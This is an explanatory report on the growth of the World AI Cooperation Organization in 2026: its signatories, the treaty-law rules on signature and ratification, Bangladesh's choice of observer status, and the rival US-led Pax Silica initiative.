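# How membership of the World AI Cooperation Organization grew after July 2026

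## The founding of the organization and the rules for joining it

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding treaty, the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, on 16 July 2026. WAICO's declared aim is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July; 每经网's Chinese news report *多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) lists them.

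The number of countries in WAICO depends on whether one counts signatories, states bound by the treaty, or observers. A signatory is a state whose representative has signed the Agreement, but it must usually take a further step, such as ratification, before the treaty binds it. An observer follows the organization's work without being a member. News reports often do not distinguish between these categories. On 17 July, the day after the ceremony, the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), which brings together the communications authorities of former Soviet states, reported in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) that WAICO had 29 member states. Those 29 states had signed the Agreement by then, but China, the host, did not ratify it until November.

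### From proposal to treaty

Li Qiang, China's premier, announced the proposal for the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, at the opening of the World AI Conference. The government had combined this yearly event with a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), Li already had Shanghai in mind for the headquarters. More than 1,500 leading figures from 73 countries and regions attended the conference, and over 30 countries sent ministerial-level officials. The organizers also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan there.

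Participants spoke highly of the idea, according to a Fudan University text that draws on the state news agency Xinhua. But over the next year no country formally announced that it would join, according to a Reuters dispatch in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, gave the first hint of the membership rules. Ma said that any willing government could join and that the new body would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, as Outlook Business reported in *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The magazine added that China had not yet disclosed the details of the charter.

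Xi Jinping, China's president, took up the proposal on 1 November 2025 in Gyeongju, South Korea, at the leaders' meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of economies around the Pacific. He hoped the organization would supply "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards. Fudan University describes this as the first time that China's top leader had formally put the plan to a multilateral summit. Xi's involvement raised the status of the plan, which China's premier had earlier announced at a trade and technology conference.

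Preparations were still under way the following summer. On 17 June 2026 the Chinese government published a white paper on global governance. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said at the press conference that China was speeding up its work on WAICO and that all parties were welcome, as Zhao reported in *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026). Fudan University, writing about the same press conference, expected preparations to "continue to move forward" at the July conference but gave no date for a signing. The signing took place 29 days after the press conference, ten days short of a year after Li's speech.

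None of these accounts identifies the states that worked with China to draft the Agreement, or gives the date of the drafting. This has some legal importance because several default rules of treaty law refer to the "negotiating states", meaning those that took part in drawing up and adopting the text.

### The ceremony of 16 July 2026

The signing took place in Shanghai on the eve of the 2026 World AI Conference. Wang Yi signed for China. António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations (UN), attended, along with representatives of other countries and international organizations. Guterres's presence lent the event standing, but WAICO is not a UN body. The Chinese ministry describes it as an independent organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

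The ministry also gives the ranks of some foreign signers, which vary. Pakistan and Laos each sent a deputy prime minister who is also foreign minister. Kazakhstan sent a deputy prime minister who runs a ministry for AI and digital development, and Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs. Belete Molla, the minister of innovation and technology, signed for Ethiopia, according to Addamah's *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (2026), which draws on the ministry's own announcement.

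Both governments agree that Russia signed, but accounts differ on who signed for it. The Chinese ministry names Maxim Oreshkin, deputy chief of staff of the Presidential Executive Office. *Кабмин одобрил подписание соглашения о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026), in the Russian parliament's newspaper Парламентская газета, names Maksut Shadaev, the minister of digital development, and quotes the government order instructing his ministry to sign. The Russian account is more likely, since the order gave that ministry the authority.

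A week before the signing, the United States and China set out rival approaches at a UN dialogue on AI, TNW reported in *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), drawing on Reuters. The United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good that could narrow inequality between countries. Analysts described WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the European Union's AI Act and the process run by the G7 group of rich democracies. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been gaining ground in Southeast Asia by helping countries build AI capacity.

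Xi announced at the conference that WAICO had been established. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, recalled the announcement at a November briefing, which the Xinhua reporters 曹 and 孙 (2026) covered in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. The announcement was reasonable as a political statement, since the founding treaty had 29 signatures. Legally, however, an organization of this kind normally begins to exist when its founding treaty enters into force and starts to bind the states that have consented to it.

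### The first 29 signatories

AsiaOne's Reuters dispatch names six signatories (Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela) and adds 10 African and 12 Asian countries, for a total of 28. The Chinese ministry reports Wang Yi's signature in one paragraph and those of "representatives of 29 countries" in another, so it is unclear from its wording whether the 29 include China.

Russian reports from November show that China is one of the 29. *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026), from the Chinese-language service of the Russian news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社), and *Правительство РФ одобрило создание международной организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), from Sostav.ru, both count Russia, China and 27 other countries. China is probably also the country missing from the Reuters breakdown, which would then cover only the states that joined the host. Otherwise, Reuters counted China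 among its 12 Asian countries and left out a state from somewhere else.

Together, the official and press accounts identify 15 of the 29 by name:

| Country | Who signed, where named | Named as a signatory by |
|---|---|---|
| Belarus | | AsiaOne, RCC |
| Brazil | | AsiaOne, Парламентская газета |
| China | Wang Yi, foreign minister | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Cuba | | AsiaOne |
| Ethiopia | Belete Molla, minister of innovation and technology | Addamah |
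| Indonesia | Airlangga Hartarto, coordinating minister for economic affairs | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Kazakhstan | Zhaslan Madiyev, deputy prime minister | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, RCC |
| Kyrgyzstan | | RCC |
| Laos | Thongsavanh Phomvihane, deputy prime minister and foreign minister | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Pakistan | Mohammad Ishaq Dar, deputy prime minister and foreign minister | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
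| Russia | Maksut Shadaev or Maxim Oreshkin (accounts differ) | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Парламентская газета |
| Serbia | | AsiaOne, Парламентская газета |
| Tajikistan | | RCC |
| Uzbekistan | | RCC |
| Venezuela | | AsiaOne |

The table is missing 14 signatories. Nine are African, since Ethiopia is the only one of the 10 African signatories listed. The other five are Asian if Reuters' group of 12 does not include China.

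The partial list includes every Central Asian state except Turkmenistan. None of the six countries that Reuters names belongs to the European Union or the G7, which fits the analysts' description of a body outside Western frameworks. Along with smaller or poorer states, the list includes China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, all large economies with AI policies of their own.

### What the Agreement is for

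The Chinese ministry summarises the Agreement in general terms. It says WAICO upholds "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a standard phrase in Chinese diplomacy, and puts people at the centre. WAICO's stated aims are to keep AI development healthy and orderly and to steer it in a beneficial, safe and fair direction.

RCC's version is more practical. It lists three objectives: widening international cooperation under the principles of the UN Charter, improving access to AI technologies and services, and promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. The main functions it lists include harmonizing technical standards, making systems interoperable (able to work with one another) and supporting open-source software. Russian press reports of July and November repeat the objectives almost word for word, so they probably draw on the same official summary and do not count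 as separate confirmation.

Both summaries describe a forum for cooperation and standards that would attract countries with little technology of their own by giving them access to it. In November, Guo also emphasized practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. Neither summary includes a power to inspect or license AI systems or to make rules that bind members, so the obligations of membership seem likely to be light, although the financial ones are unknown.

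### Signature, ratification, acceptance and accession

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980, sets out the general rules for how states join treaties. China and Russia are both parties to it. Under Article 5, these rules also apply to treaties that set up international organizations, subject to any relevant rules of the organization.

A state's representative first signs the final text. Under Article 7, the signer normally needs "full powers", a document showing that the government has authorised the signature. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers don't need one, so Wang Yi could sign without it as foreign minister. A digital minister would ordinarily need the document.

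Some treaties bind a state as soon as it signs (Article 12). Many others require the state to confirm its signature later, which gives the government time to consult parliament or change its laws. In the meantime, Article 18 requires the signatory only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state can end this duty by making clear that it does not intend to become a party, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court.

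Ratification is the usual form of confirmation. Within a country, the word often means the legislature's vote to approve a treaty, but under the Vienna Convention it means the international act by which a state declares to other states that it consents to the treaty. The legislature's vote does not complete that act. Under Article 16 of the Convention, unless the treaty provides otherwise, consent takes effect when the state exchanges its formal document with the other states, deposits it, or, if the treaty allows, gives notice of it.

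Acceptance has the same international effect as ratification. Governments often use it where their own law lets the executive approve a treaty without a parliamentary vote. Coverage of WAICO has already blurred the distinction. In its Chinese headline, 俄罗斯卫星通讯社 described the Russian government's approval of the Agreement as *pizhun*, the word China's legislature used for its ratification. The Russian resolution quoted below the headline uses the verb "accept".

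A state that did not sign the treaty can consent to it in a single step, called accession. Under Article 15, accession is possible only if the treaty provides for it or the states concerned agree to it in some other way.

All these documents and notices go to a depositary. The depositary can be one or more states, an international organization, or the organization's chief administrative officer. It holds the original text of the treaty, receives signatures and notices of consent, passes them on, and tells the states entitled to join when enough of them have consented for the treaty to enter into force. Under Article 76, it must act impartially, even if it is a party with an interest in the treaty's success.

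### The clauses on membership

The official announcements of 2026 describe the Agreement's aims but include little about its rules. The Chinese ministry's account of the ceremony mentions membership only in the phrase "founding members". *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), the Chinese legislature's decision to ratify as printed in the Beijing Daily (北京日报), is one sentence long and quotes nothing from the treaty. Press reports of the Russian resolution repeat the decision to accept and the stated aims. However, Article 80 of the Vienna Convention requires the Agreement to be sent to the UN Secretariat for registration and publication once it is in force.

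There are only policy statements on who may join, all from the Chinese government. Ma Zhaoxu spoke of any willing government in 2025, Wang Yi spoke of all parties in June 2026, and Guo said in November that China welcomed more countries. These statements show that the host wants a large membership, but they leave open whether existing members must approve a newcomer and whether a body such as the European Union could join alongside states.

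In July the Chinese ministry gave the title of founding member to the 29 states that had signed on the 16th. On 9 November Guo put the number of founding members at 38, according to 曹 and 孙. The first 29 and the eight that signed in late July make 37, so at least one other state must also have the title. A country could still receive it by signing after the ceremony. Neither statement gives a cut-off date or attaches any privilege to the title, such as a seat on a governing council or a lower contribution, so it may be only an honour.

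China is probably the depositary. The Russian resolution instructs the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government that Russia has accepted the Agreement, as Казаков reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). A state sends such a notice to the depositary, and host governments often fill that role. But the reports of the resolution do not use the word "depositary", and a notice to the host could have another basis in the Agreement.

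For the other rules, the announcements and reports give no clause at all. The Vienna Convention supplies a fallback for some of them:

- The last date for signing is unknown. Signature stayed open for at least two weeks after the ceremony, since eight countries signed on 30 and 31 July. The Convention has no general deadline, and each treaty sets its own.
- Whether a state can accede after signature closes depends on the Agreement or on a later decision of its parties. China's welcome to further countries does not reveal which route they would take.
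- Observers have no rights under the Convention. Whether they may speak, receive documents or sit in on closed meetings is for the Agreement to settle, or for rules that the members adopt afterwards.
- What members pay is also unknown, including whether contributions are compulsory and whether richer members pay more.
- The same goes for voting. Equal votes, weighted votes and decision by consensus are all common in international organizations, and they would give China very different degrees of influence.
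- A member that wants to leave follows the treaty's own clause on withdrawal. If there is none, Article 56 allows withdrawal only where the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

The count of members depends most on how many ratifications the Agreement needs to enter into force. Treaties that found organizations usually set this number well below the number of signatories, so that a few slow parliaments cannot hold up the rest. If the Agreement has no such clause and the negotiating states have not agreed on another arrangement, Article 24 of the Convention requires every negotiating state to consent first. China's legislature approved the Agreement on 6 November 2026 and Russia's government published its acceptance on 18 November, but without knowing the required number, nobody can tell how close the treaty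 is to taking effect. In his briefing of 9 November, Guo still spoke of preparations to establish WAICO and bring it into operation.

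## Eight more countries sign on 30 and 31 July 2026

Two weeks after the Shanghai ceremony, eight more countries signed the Agreement. Dominica (not the Dominican Republic) signed on 30 July. The next day Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed in front of Liu Bin, a Chinese assistant foreign minister, who also held a group meeting with their representatives. Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July too, but the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them separately and does not place them at the meeting.

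The eight new signatories brought the total to 37, up from the 29 countries, including China, that signed on 16 July. The total grew by more than a quarter in 15 days, but the number of states bound by the treaty probably did not change, since even China and Russia took a further step after signing.

Togo, Sudan and Tanzania raised the number of African signatories from 10, by Reuters' count, to 13. Brunei and Vietnam joined Indonesia and Laos, so at least four members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had signed. After Iran signed, all ten members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (a security and economic grouping that China and Russia lead) except India were known signatories.

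### Who signed for each country

The table follows the Chinese ministry's English notice, without the honorifics.

| Country | Date | Who signed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominica | 30 July | Martin Charles | Ambassador to China |
| Brunei | 31 July | Mohammed Riza bin Mohammed Yunos | Minister of transport and infocommunications |
| Togo | 31 July | Cina Lawson | Minister of public service efficiency and digital transformation |
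| Iran | 31 July | Abdolreza Rahmani Fazli | Ambassador to China |
| Sudan | 31 July | Omer Eisa Ahmed | Ambassador to China |
| Vietnam | 31 July | Hoang Van Tuan | Chargé d'affaires ad interim in China |
| Georgia | 31 July | Paata Kalandadze | Ambassador to China |
| Tanzania | 31 July | Suleiman Haji Suleiman | Ambassador to China |

Two of the names differ in another English version, Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), which lists Pengiran Dato Shamhary as signing for Brunei and Omer Mohamed Ahmed Siddig for Sudan. The Chinese text in CCTV News's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) supports the ministry's version for Brunei, because it calls the minister *Ruizha*, a Chinese rendering of Riza. Shamhary took over the same Bruneian ministry in 2022, so Fudan may have used an old list of office-holders. For Sudan, the Chinese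 text gives only *Oumaer*, which fits the "Omer" in both versions. The ministry's page is the better authority for his full name, since its own officials received the ambassador.

### What the signers' ranks mean

An ambassador's signature has the same legal effect as a minister's, provided the government has authorised it. None of the eight signers was a head of state, head of government or foreign minister, so they all needed authorisation, Brunei's minister as much as Vietnam's chargé d'affaires. Without specific authorisation, an ambassador can only adopt the text of a treaty between their own country and the host country. The states concerned can agree to do without the usual document granting full powers, but under Article 8 of the Vienna Convention, an unauthorised signature has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

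The decision behind such a document usually comes from the government as a whole. Russia's government, for example, issued its July order after the digital ministry proposed signing and the foreign and justice ministries and other agencies agreed. Парламентская газета reported that the order appeared on Russia's official legal portal on 17 July, the day after the ceremony. A government can therefore publish its authorisation after the signature, or not at all. The Chinese notice mentions no cabinet decision by any of the eight, and neither does the Georgian foreign ministry's announcement of the country's signature, but this does not mean the signers lacked authority.

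The rank of the person who signed partly reflects how much ceremony a government wanted, or could arrange at short notice. Brunei and Togo sent the ministers responsible for digital affairs, whose departments would probably handle any cooperation that followed. The other six relied on diplomats already posted to China. The World AI Conference had given ministers another reason to be in Shanghai in mid-July, but no comparable event brought them to China at the end of the month.

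Vietnam's signer, a chargé d'affaires ad interim, had the lowest rank. This is weak evidence of reluctance, because a chargé runs an embassy when the ambassador's post is vacant or the ambassador cannot act, and Vietnam may have had no ambassador available that day.

### What the eight governments hoped to gain

The Chinese notice records the signatures but doesn't give any country's reasons for signing. The governments seem to have explained little in public. Georgia's public record is the fullest, though its ministers were discussing AI cooperation in general rather than the decision to sign.

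Mariam Kvrivishvili, Georgia's minister of economy and sustainable development, led a delegation to the Shanghai conference on 17 and 18 July. Kalandadze, who would sign the Agreement two weeks later, was in the delegation, according to the Georgian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Georgian Ambassador Participates in International Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kvrivishvili argued there that "no country can realise the full potential of artificial intelligence on its own", the Georgian outlet Imedi (2026) reported. She said that the partnership with China showed that close cooperation could turn shared goals into action, and that choices made now would decide whether AI divided the world or brought it together.

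Kvrivishvili also announced that Georgia and China had set up a joint working group on AI under a bilateral memorandum, according to Polskie Radio's *Georgia, China establish joint AI working group* (2026). Georgia therefore had a direct channel to Beijing on AI before it signed the Agreement. WAICO membership could add contact with the other signatories and a say in common standards. It may also have been an easy way to show goodwill towards a partner that Georgia was already courting. The Georgian announcement of the signature gives only the facts of the event, so it supports neither reading.

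Georgia also did not treat the Agreement as an alternative to European rules. In September 2024 Rati Bregadze, then justice minister, signed the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, as reported in Agenda.ge's *Georgian Justice Minister signs CoE convention on AI* (2024). The Council of Europe is a human rights organization separate from the European Union, and Georgia is the only one of the eight countries that belongs to it. Bregadze called the convention the first binding international document meant to balance the use of AI against the protection of human rights. The convention sets obligations on how states use and regulate AI, while the Agreement creates a body for cooperation, so a state can sign both without contradiction. As Georgia's case shows, a state that signs the WAICO Agreement is not necessarily taking sides.

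There is only indirect evidence of why Vietnam signed. *29 quốc gia ký thỏa thuận thành lập Tổ chức Hợp tác* (Nguyễn, 2026), a report from Vietnam's state news agency dated 17 July, described the Agreement as opening a new mechanism for international cooperation in governing and developing AI. The description is favourable, but it is not a statement of government policy, and it appeared two weeks before Vietnam signed. China's help with AI capacity in Southeast Asia, which an Asian diplomat described to Reuters in July, may explain why both Vietnam and Brunei signed, but that is one diplomat's view of a whole region. Brunei chose a minister to sign, which suggests that it wanted the signature noticed but does not show what it expected in return.

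Iran's interest is easier to guess. American sanctions and export controls cut the country off from most advanced chips and many commercial AI services, and one of WAICO's declared objectives is to improve access to AI technology. It is doubtful how much WAICO could help, because the functions reported so far, such as common standards and support for open-source software, do not replace missing hardware. Iranian developers can also download China's openly released models without Iran being a member. Iran's government might value membership more as a seat in an international body where the United States has no veto.

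China has promised that the organization will give developing countries practical help, such as training and access to technology, and this is most likely what attracted Togo, Sudan, Tanzania and Dominica. None of the four governments appears to have named a project, a sum of money or a service that it expects to receive.

### Why the signatures came within two days

A deadline most likely explains why the eight countries signed within two days. According to the Georgian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Georgian Ambassador Signs Agreement on the Establishment of the World AI Cooperation* (2026), the Agreement "remained open for signature until July 31, 2026". Georgia had just signed the treaty, so its foreign ministry was in a good position to know. The timing of the signatures also fits a deadline, since one country signed on 30 July and seven on 31 July, while no announcement records a signature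 between 17 and 29 July.

However, the Chinese ministry's notice does not mention a deadline, and the Agreement's clause on signature, which could confirm one, has not been found. The Georgian sentence leaves open whether the parties could extend the period and what a country that missed it would have to do. If signature closed permanently on 31 July, countries joining later would need another route, such as accession.

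Liu Bin's meeting could explain why five of the eight countries signed together, since hosts often gather several signers on one day for convenience. But Dominica's ambassador signed a day earlier, and the notice lists Georgia and Tanzania apart from the group. Three sets of signatures in two days seem more consistent with a deadline than with a single ceremony. China may also have pressed undecided governments in the second half of July, and a closing date would have given it a good argument, although neither ministry describes such a campaign.

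A deadline does not explain why the eight countries missed the ceremony on 16 July. Distance is unlikely to have kept Georgia away, since its minister and ambassador were both in Shanghai on 17 July. Its government may not have finished its internal approvals, or may not yet have decided whether to sign. Russia's example shows that many ministries can have a say before a country signs. Even less is known about why the other seven missed the ceremony.

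Countries may also have hurried to sign to gain founding status. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that the 29 countries became founding members by signing on 16 July. By that wording, signing conferred the status, so a country that signed two weeks later, while the treaty was still open, could reasonably claim it too.

China set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development lender based in Beijing, in the same way. Fifty countries signed its founding treaty at a ceremony in June 2015. Another seven signed before the signing period closed at the end of that year, and the bank counts all 57 as founding members. If the WAICO Agreement follows the same model, the signing deadline was also the deadline for becoming a founding member.

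Neither the Chinese notice of 31 July nor the Georgian announcement calls the new signatories founding members. The strongest evidence that they are founding members is China's later count of 38, which is hard to reach without them. No published document lists the founding members by name or states the condition for becoming one.

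## Bangladesh chooses to enter as an observer, August 2026

On 1 August 2026, a day after the Agreement apparently closed for signature, Bangladesh's foreign ministry announced the country would join WAICO "initially as an observer". The same day, Prime Minister Tarique Rahman met an American envoy who wanted Bangladesh to join Pax Silica, a US-led technology initiative.

### The ministry's statement

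The ministry posted its statement on Facebook, according to the Daily Observer's *BD to join China-led WAICO as observer* (2026). The ministry said the government had decided to engage with the new organization and listed four of WAICO's aims, which the state news agency BSS reported in *Bangladesh joins global AI body as WAICO observer* (2026): deeper cooperation on innovation, a narrower digital divide, an "open, fair and non-discriminatory environment" for AI, and regulation that keeps the technology safe and beneficial.

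All four are the organization's own aims. Neither BSS nor UNB's *Bangladesh decides to join Shanghai-based WAICO as observer*, which gives a similar text, reports a reason specific to Bangladesh, such as a training programme or project the government hoped to attract. Narrowing the digital divide and keeping access open would suit a country that imports most of its technology, but the ministry did not make that argument.

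The word "initially" suggests that full membership might follow, but the ministry set no date or condition for it. If signature did close on 31 July, Bangladesh would probably have to join by accession. Dhaka may have preferred to watch before committing itself, or it may have failed to finish its internal approvals before the deadline, which none of the reports mentions.

Some coverage went further than the statement. BSS wrote in its headline that Bangladesh was joining, but its article mentioned only a decision to join, and no report describes China or the other signatories accepting the request. BSS also mentioned only the 29 countries that signed on 16 July, although eight more had signed in the previous two days. The Daily Observer, without giving a source, named Malaysia, South Africa and Senegal among the early members. If it was right, 18 of the first 29 signatories are known by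 name, and at least five ASEAN members had signed by the end of July.

### What Dhaka gained and avoided

Because Bangladesh did not sign the Agreement, it had no duty as a signatory to avoid defeating the Agreement's purpose, and it did not need to ratify it. It also put off any question of paying contributions. These advantages may be small, since the published summaries of the Agreement suggest that its obligations are light.

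The political benefit of observer status was probably larger. Rahman was asking American companies to invest, and signing a Chinese-led treaty that week would have been harder to explain to Washington. As an observer, Bangladesh could show Beijing some goodwill and perhaps follow the organization's early work, while telling the United States that it had made no commitment.

Observers in international organizations normally have no vote, so Bangladesh will probably have none when WAICO's members settle its budget and procedures and choose its first officials, which is likely to happen early on. Bangladesh may also have lost the chance to be a founding member. The Agreement's clause on observers is not public, so it is unknown whether they can use the training and technology that China has promised to developing countries.

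WAICO probably could not formally admit anyone in August. The Agreement does not appear to have been in force, so the organization probably had no governing body that could approve an observer. The Vienna Convention allows treaty provisions to apply before entry into force in some cases. Under Article 25, states can apply a treaty provisionally if the treaty says so or the negotiating states agree. Under Article 24, clauses on matters that must arise before entry into force, such as the depositary's work, apply as soon as the states adopt the text. Admitting observers is not obviously one of those matters.

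States can also set up a temporary body to prepare for a treaty and let outsiders attend. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force, but its Preparatory Commission has admitted Pakistan, which never signed the treaty, as an observer. The signatories created that commission by a separate resolution and gave it its own rules. China has mentioned preparations for WAICO but has not described a body of this kind. Bangladesh's status in August was therefore most likely an understanding with the host government that the organization would have to confirm once it existed.

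The reports on Bangladesh name no other observer state, and the Chinese notices of July list only signatories. Other observers may exist, but there are no published terms to compare with Bangladesh's. In a loose parallel, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended the launch of Pax Silica without signing its declaration, according to Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*. By November 2026 the Emirates was signing a later declaration under the initiative, so attending without signing did not prevent it from taking part later.

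### Pax Silica

The US State Department leads Pax Silica, which began in December 2025. It aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to semiconductors and data centres, and to make participants less dependent on suppliers that could cut them off, which in practice mainly means China. *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs, calls the goal a "China-free" ecosystem.

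Seven countries signed the founding Pax Silica Declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026, 25 had signed, according to the *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) from ITIF, a Washington think tank. India joined on 20 February, and ten countries signed in one week in June.

Participants commit to joint projects, shared investment and safeguards for sensitive technology. A separate statement on AI policy has more signatories, 35 by ITIF's count. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that these signatories promise to favour growth over strict regulation of AI. That promise is in tension with the fourth aim in Dhaka's announcement, to advance AI regulation, although a government could join the supply-chain initiative without signing the statement.

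Pax Silica is a looser arrangement than WAICO, based on declarations instead of a founding treaty. It deals with who makes, finances and supplies the technology. A government could find both useful, but Pax Silica is more likely to affect which companies' equipment that government buys.

### The American offer

Sergio Gor, the US special envoy for South and Central Asia, was in Dhaka from 30 July to 1 August. Rahman had chosen China for his first overseas tour as prime minister, from 22 to 26 June. That visit produced 15 memorandums of understanding, two agreements and a Chinese pledge of about US$300 million, according to *Recalibrating Foreign Policy*, from the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore.

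Yao Wen, the Chinese ambassador, called on Foreign Minister Khalilur Rahman on 30 July, a couple of hours before Gor did, according to The Wire's *As Dhaka Deepens China Relations, US Mounts Strategic Push in Bangladesh*. Reporters then asked Rahman whether Chinese AI had come up in his talks with Gor. He replied that "two rival systems are taking shape" and mentioned WAICO in the same exchange, the Daily Observer reported.

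Gor raised Pax Silica with the prime minister on 1 August, the earliest invitation mentioned in any of the reports. Accounts differ on how firm it was. The Wire reported that Gor urged Bangladesh to join, and Indian media wrote of an offer. The Bangladeshi foreign ministry said Bangladesh had "significant potential" to become a partner, according to The Pioneer's *Gor calls on Bangladesh PM to join Pax Silica initiative* (2026), which drew on the Dhaka Tribune. The Dhaka daily Manab Zamin, in *চীনা এআই সংস্থার পর্যবেক্ষক হওয়ার সিদ্ধান্ত বাংলাদেশের* (2026), reported only that Bangladesh might get the opportunity in future. Gor's own post about the meeting, as quoted by The Pioneer, mentions economic cooperation but not Pax Silica. The envoy's encouragement can fairly be called an invitation, but nobody has produced a formal offer with terms.

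The WAICO announcement came hours after this meeting, according to The Wire. The decision probably predated the meeting, so it was probably not a rebuff. The foreign minister had brought up WAICO two days before, and a government rarely settles its position on an international organization in an afternoon. But Dhaka chose when to announce the decision, and it could have waited until Gor had left.

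Rahman also invited American investment in warehousing, agriculture and information technology, and his office announced that about 45 executives from 25 leading US companies would visit the following week. Gor pointed out that Washington had revised its travel advisory for Bangladesh, which he presented as a signal to investors.

### The debate over taking part in both

Few Bangladeshi officials debated the matter publicly. Many of the published arguments for Pax Silica came from Indians, whose government belongs to the initiative and wants less Chinese influence in Bangladesh.

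The argument for staying close to both powers starts with trade. China is Bangladesh's largest source of imports and a major lender and builder, while the United States and India are important export markets. *Bangladesh Offered a Place in US-India's Pax Silica*, by the Indian news agency UNI in South Asian Herald, makes this argument and adds that ties with Beijing give Dhaka a way to extract concessions from Washington and Delhi. A September brief from the Singapore institute ISAS (2026) similarly described engagement with China as part of a wider effort to expand Bangladesh's options, and pointed to the country's growing ties with Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

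Kazakhstan had already shown that a country could be in both Pax Silica and WAICO. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) listed it as a Pax Silica member in June, three weeks before its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO Agreement. But Kazakhstan produces uranium and other minerals that Pax Silica's members want, so Washington may have been more patient with it than it would be with Bangladesh.

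Those who wanted Dhaka to choose Pax Silica argued that full commitment would bring larger gains. Pinak Chakravarty, a former senior official in India's foreign ministry, told UNI that joining would bring Bangladesh into an important economic network. Serving Indian officials suggested that the Japanese-backed port at Matarbari in southern Bangladesh could become part of a supply chain with the semiconductor complex India is building in Assam. UNI also noted that Washington had tied tariff preferences for Bangladeshi textiles to defence and other matters outside trade. Because Bangladesh's economy depends on garment exports, those preferences may be a stronger reason to please Washington than any promise of chip factories.

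American objections to Chinese technology also make it harder to stay in both. A senior Bangladeshi foreign ministry official told The Wire anonymously that the WAICO decision had raised concerns in Washington because of China's growing role in undersea cables, 5G, AI and military technology. The official said the United States would prefer Bangladesh to work with Western countries or their partners in these fields. If so, the dispute was less about Bangladesh's participation in WAICO than about the technology contracts that might follow.

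A country might be able to keep Chinese and American technology apart. The same article describes a military information agreement that Washington has long sought with Bangladesh. An official said Bangladesh could sign it and still buy weapons elsewhere, but a Chinese contractor could not repair American equipment. Dhaka was reportedly preparing to buy 20 Chinese J-10CE fighters at the time. A similar arrangement for AI would let Bangladesh use both suppliers, but it would have to run separate systems. Keeping systems separate is harder with a telephone network or a data centre than with aircraft, because the parts have to work together.

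Pax Silica's members also still depend on China. HIIA's paper identifies rare earth refining, which China dominates, as a bottleneck for the whole initiative. This dependence weakens the claim that Bangladesh must cut its Chinese ties to be useful, though Washington wants new partners to help reduce it.

An analysis in The Diplomat, summarised by the Indian news agency IANS in *Pax Silica offers opportunity but raises questions for Bangladesh* (2026), disputed an assumption both camps tended to make, that Bangladesh had something to bargain with. Bangladesh exports about $8 million of semiconductors a year and wants to reach $1 billion by 2030, a 125-fold increase. It has only around 700 chip designers, according to Prothom Alo's *Sustainable path to Bangladesh's semiconductor future*. The Diplomat's analysis also cited unreliable electricity and weak research capacity, and warned that joining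 Pax Silica could bring expectations about technical standards and the choice of suppliers. On this view, neither membership would do much until Bangladesh had more engineers and better infrastructure. That is persuasive for chips, but it applies less to WAICO, whose promised help with skills is aimed at countries in this position.

Domestic politics complicated the choice further. UNI expected ministers and parties close to Beijing to resist Pax Silica. Gor had also met Dinesh Trivedi, India's high commissioner, in Dhaka, and UNI's sources thought the two had probably discussed the offer before Gor made it. An Indian diplomat told The Wire that the meeting was routine, but the Islamist party Jamaat criticised it, according to *Daily Bangladesh Watch* (2026), from the Centre for Peace Studies in New Delhi. Relations with Delhi were already poor, so an American proposal that appeared to involve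 India would be harder for Rahman to accept.

### From September to December 2026

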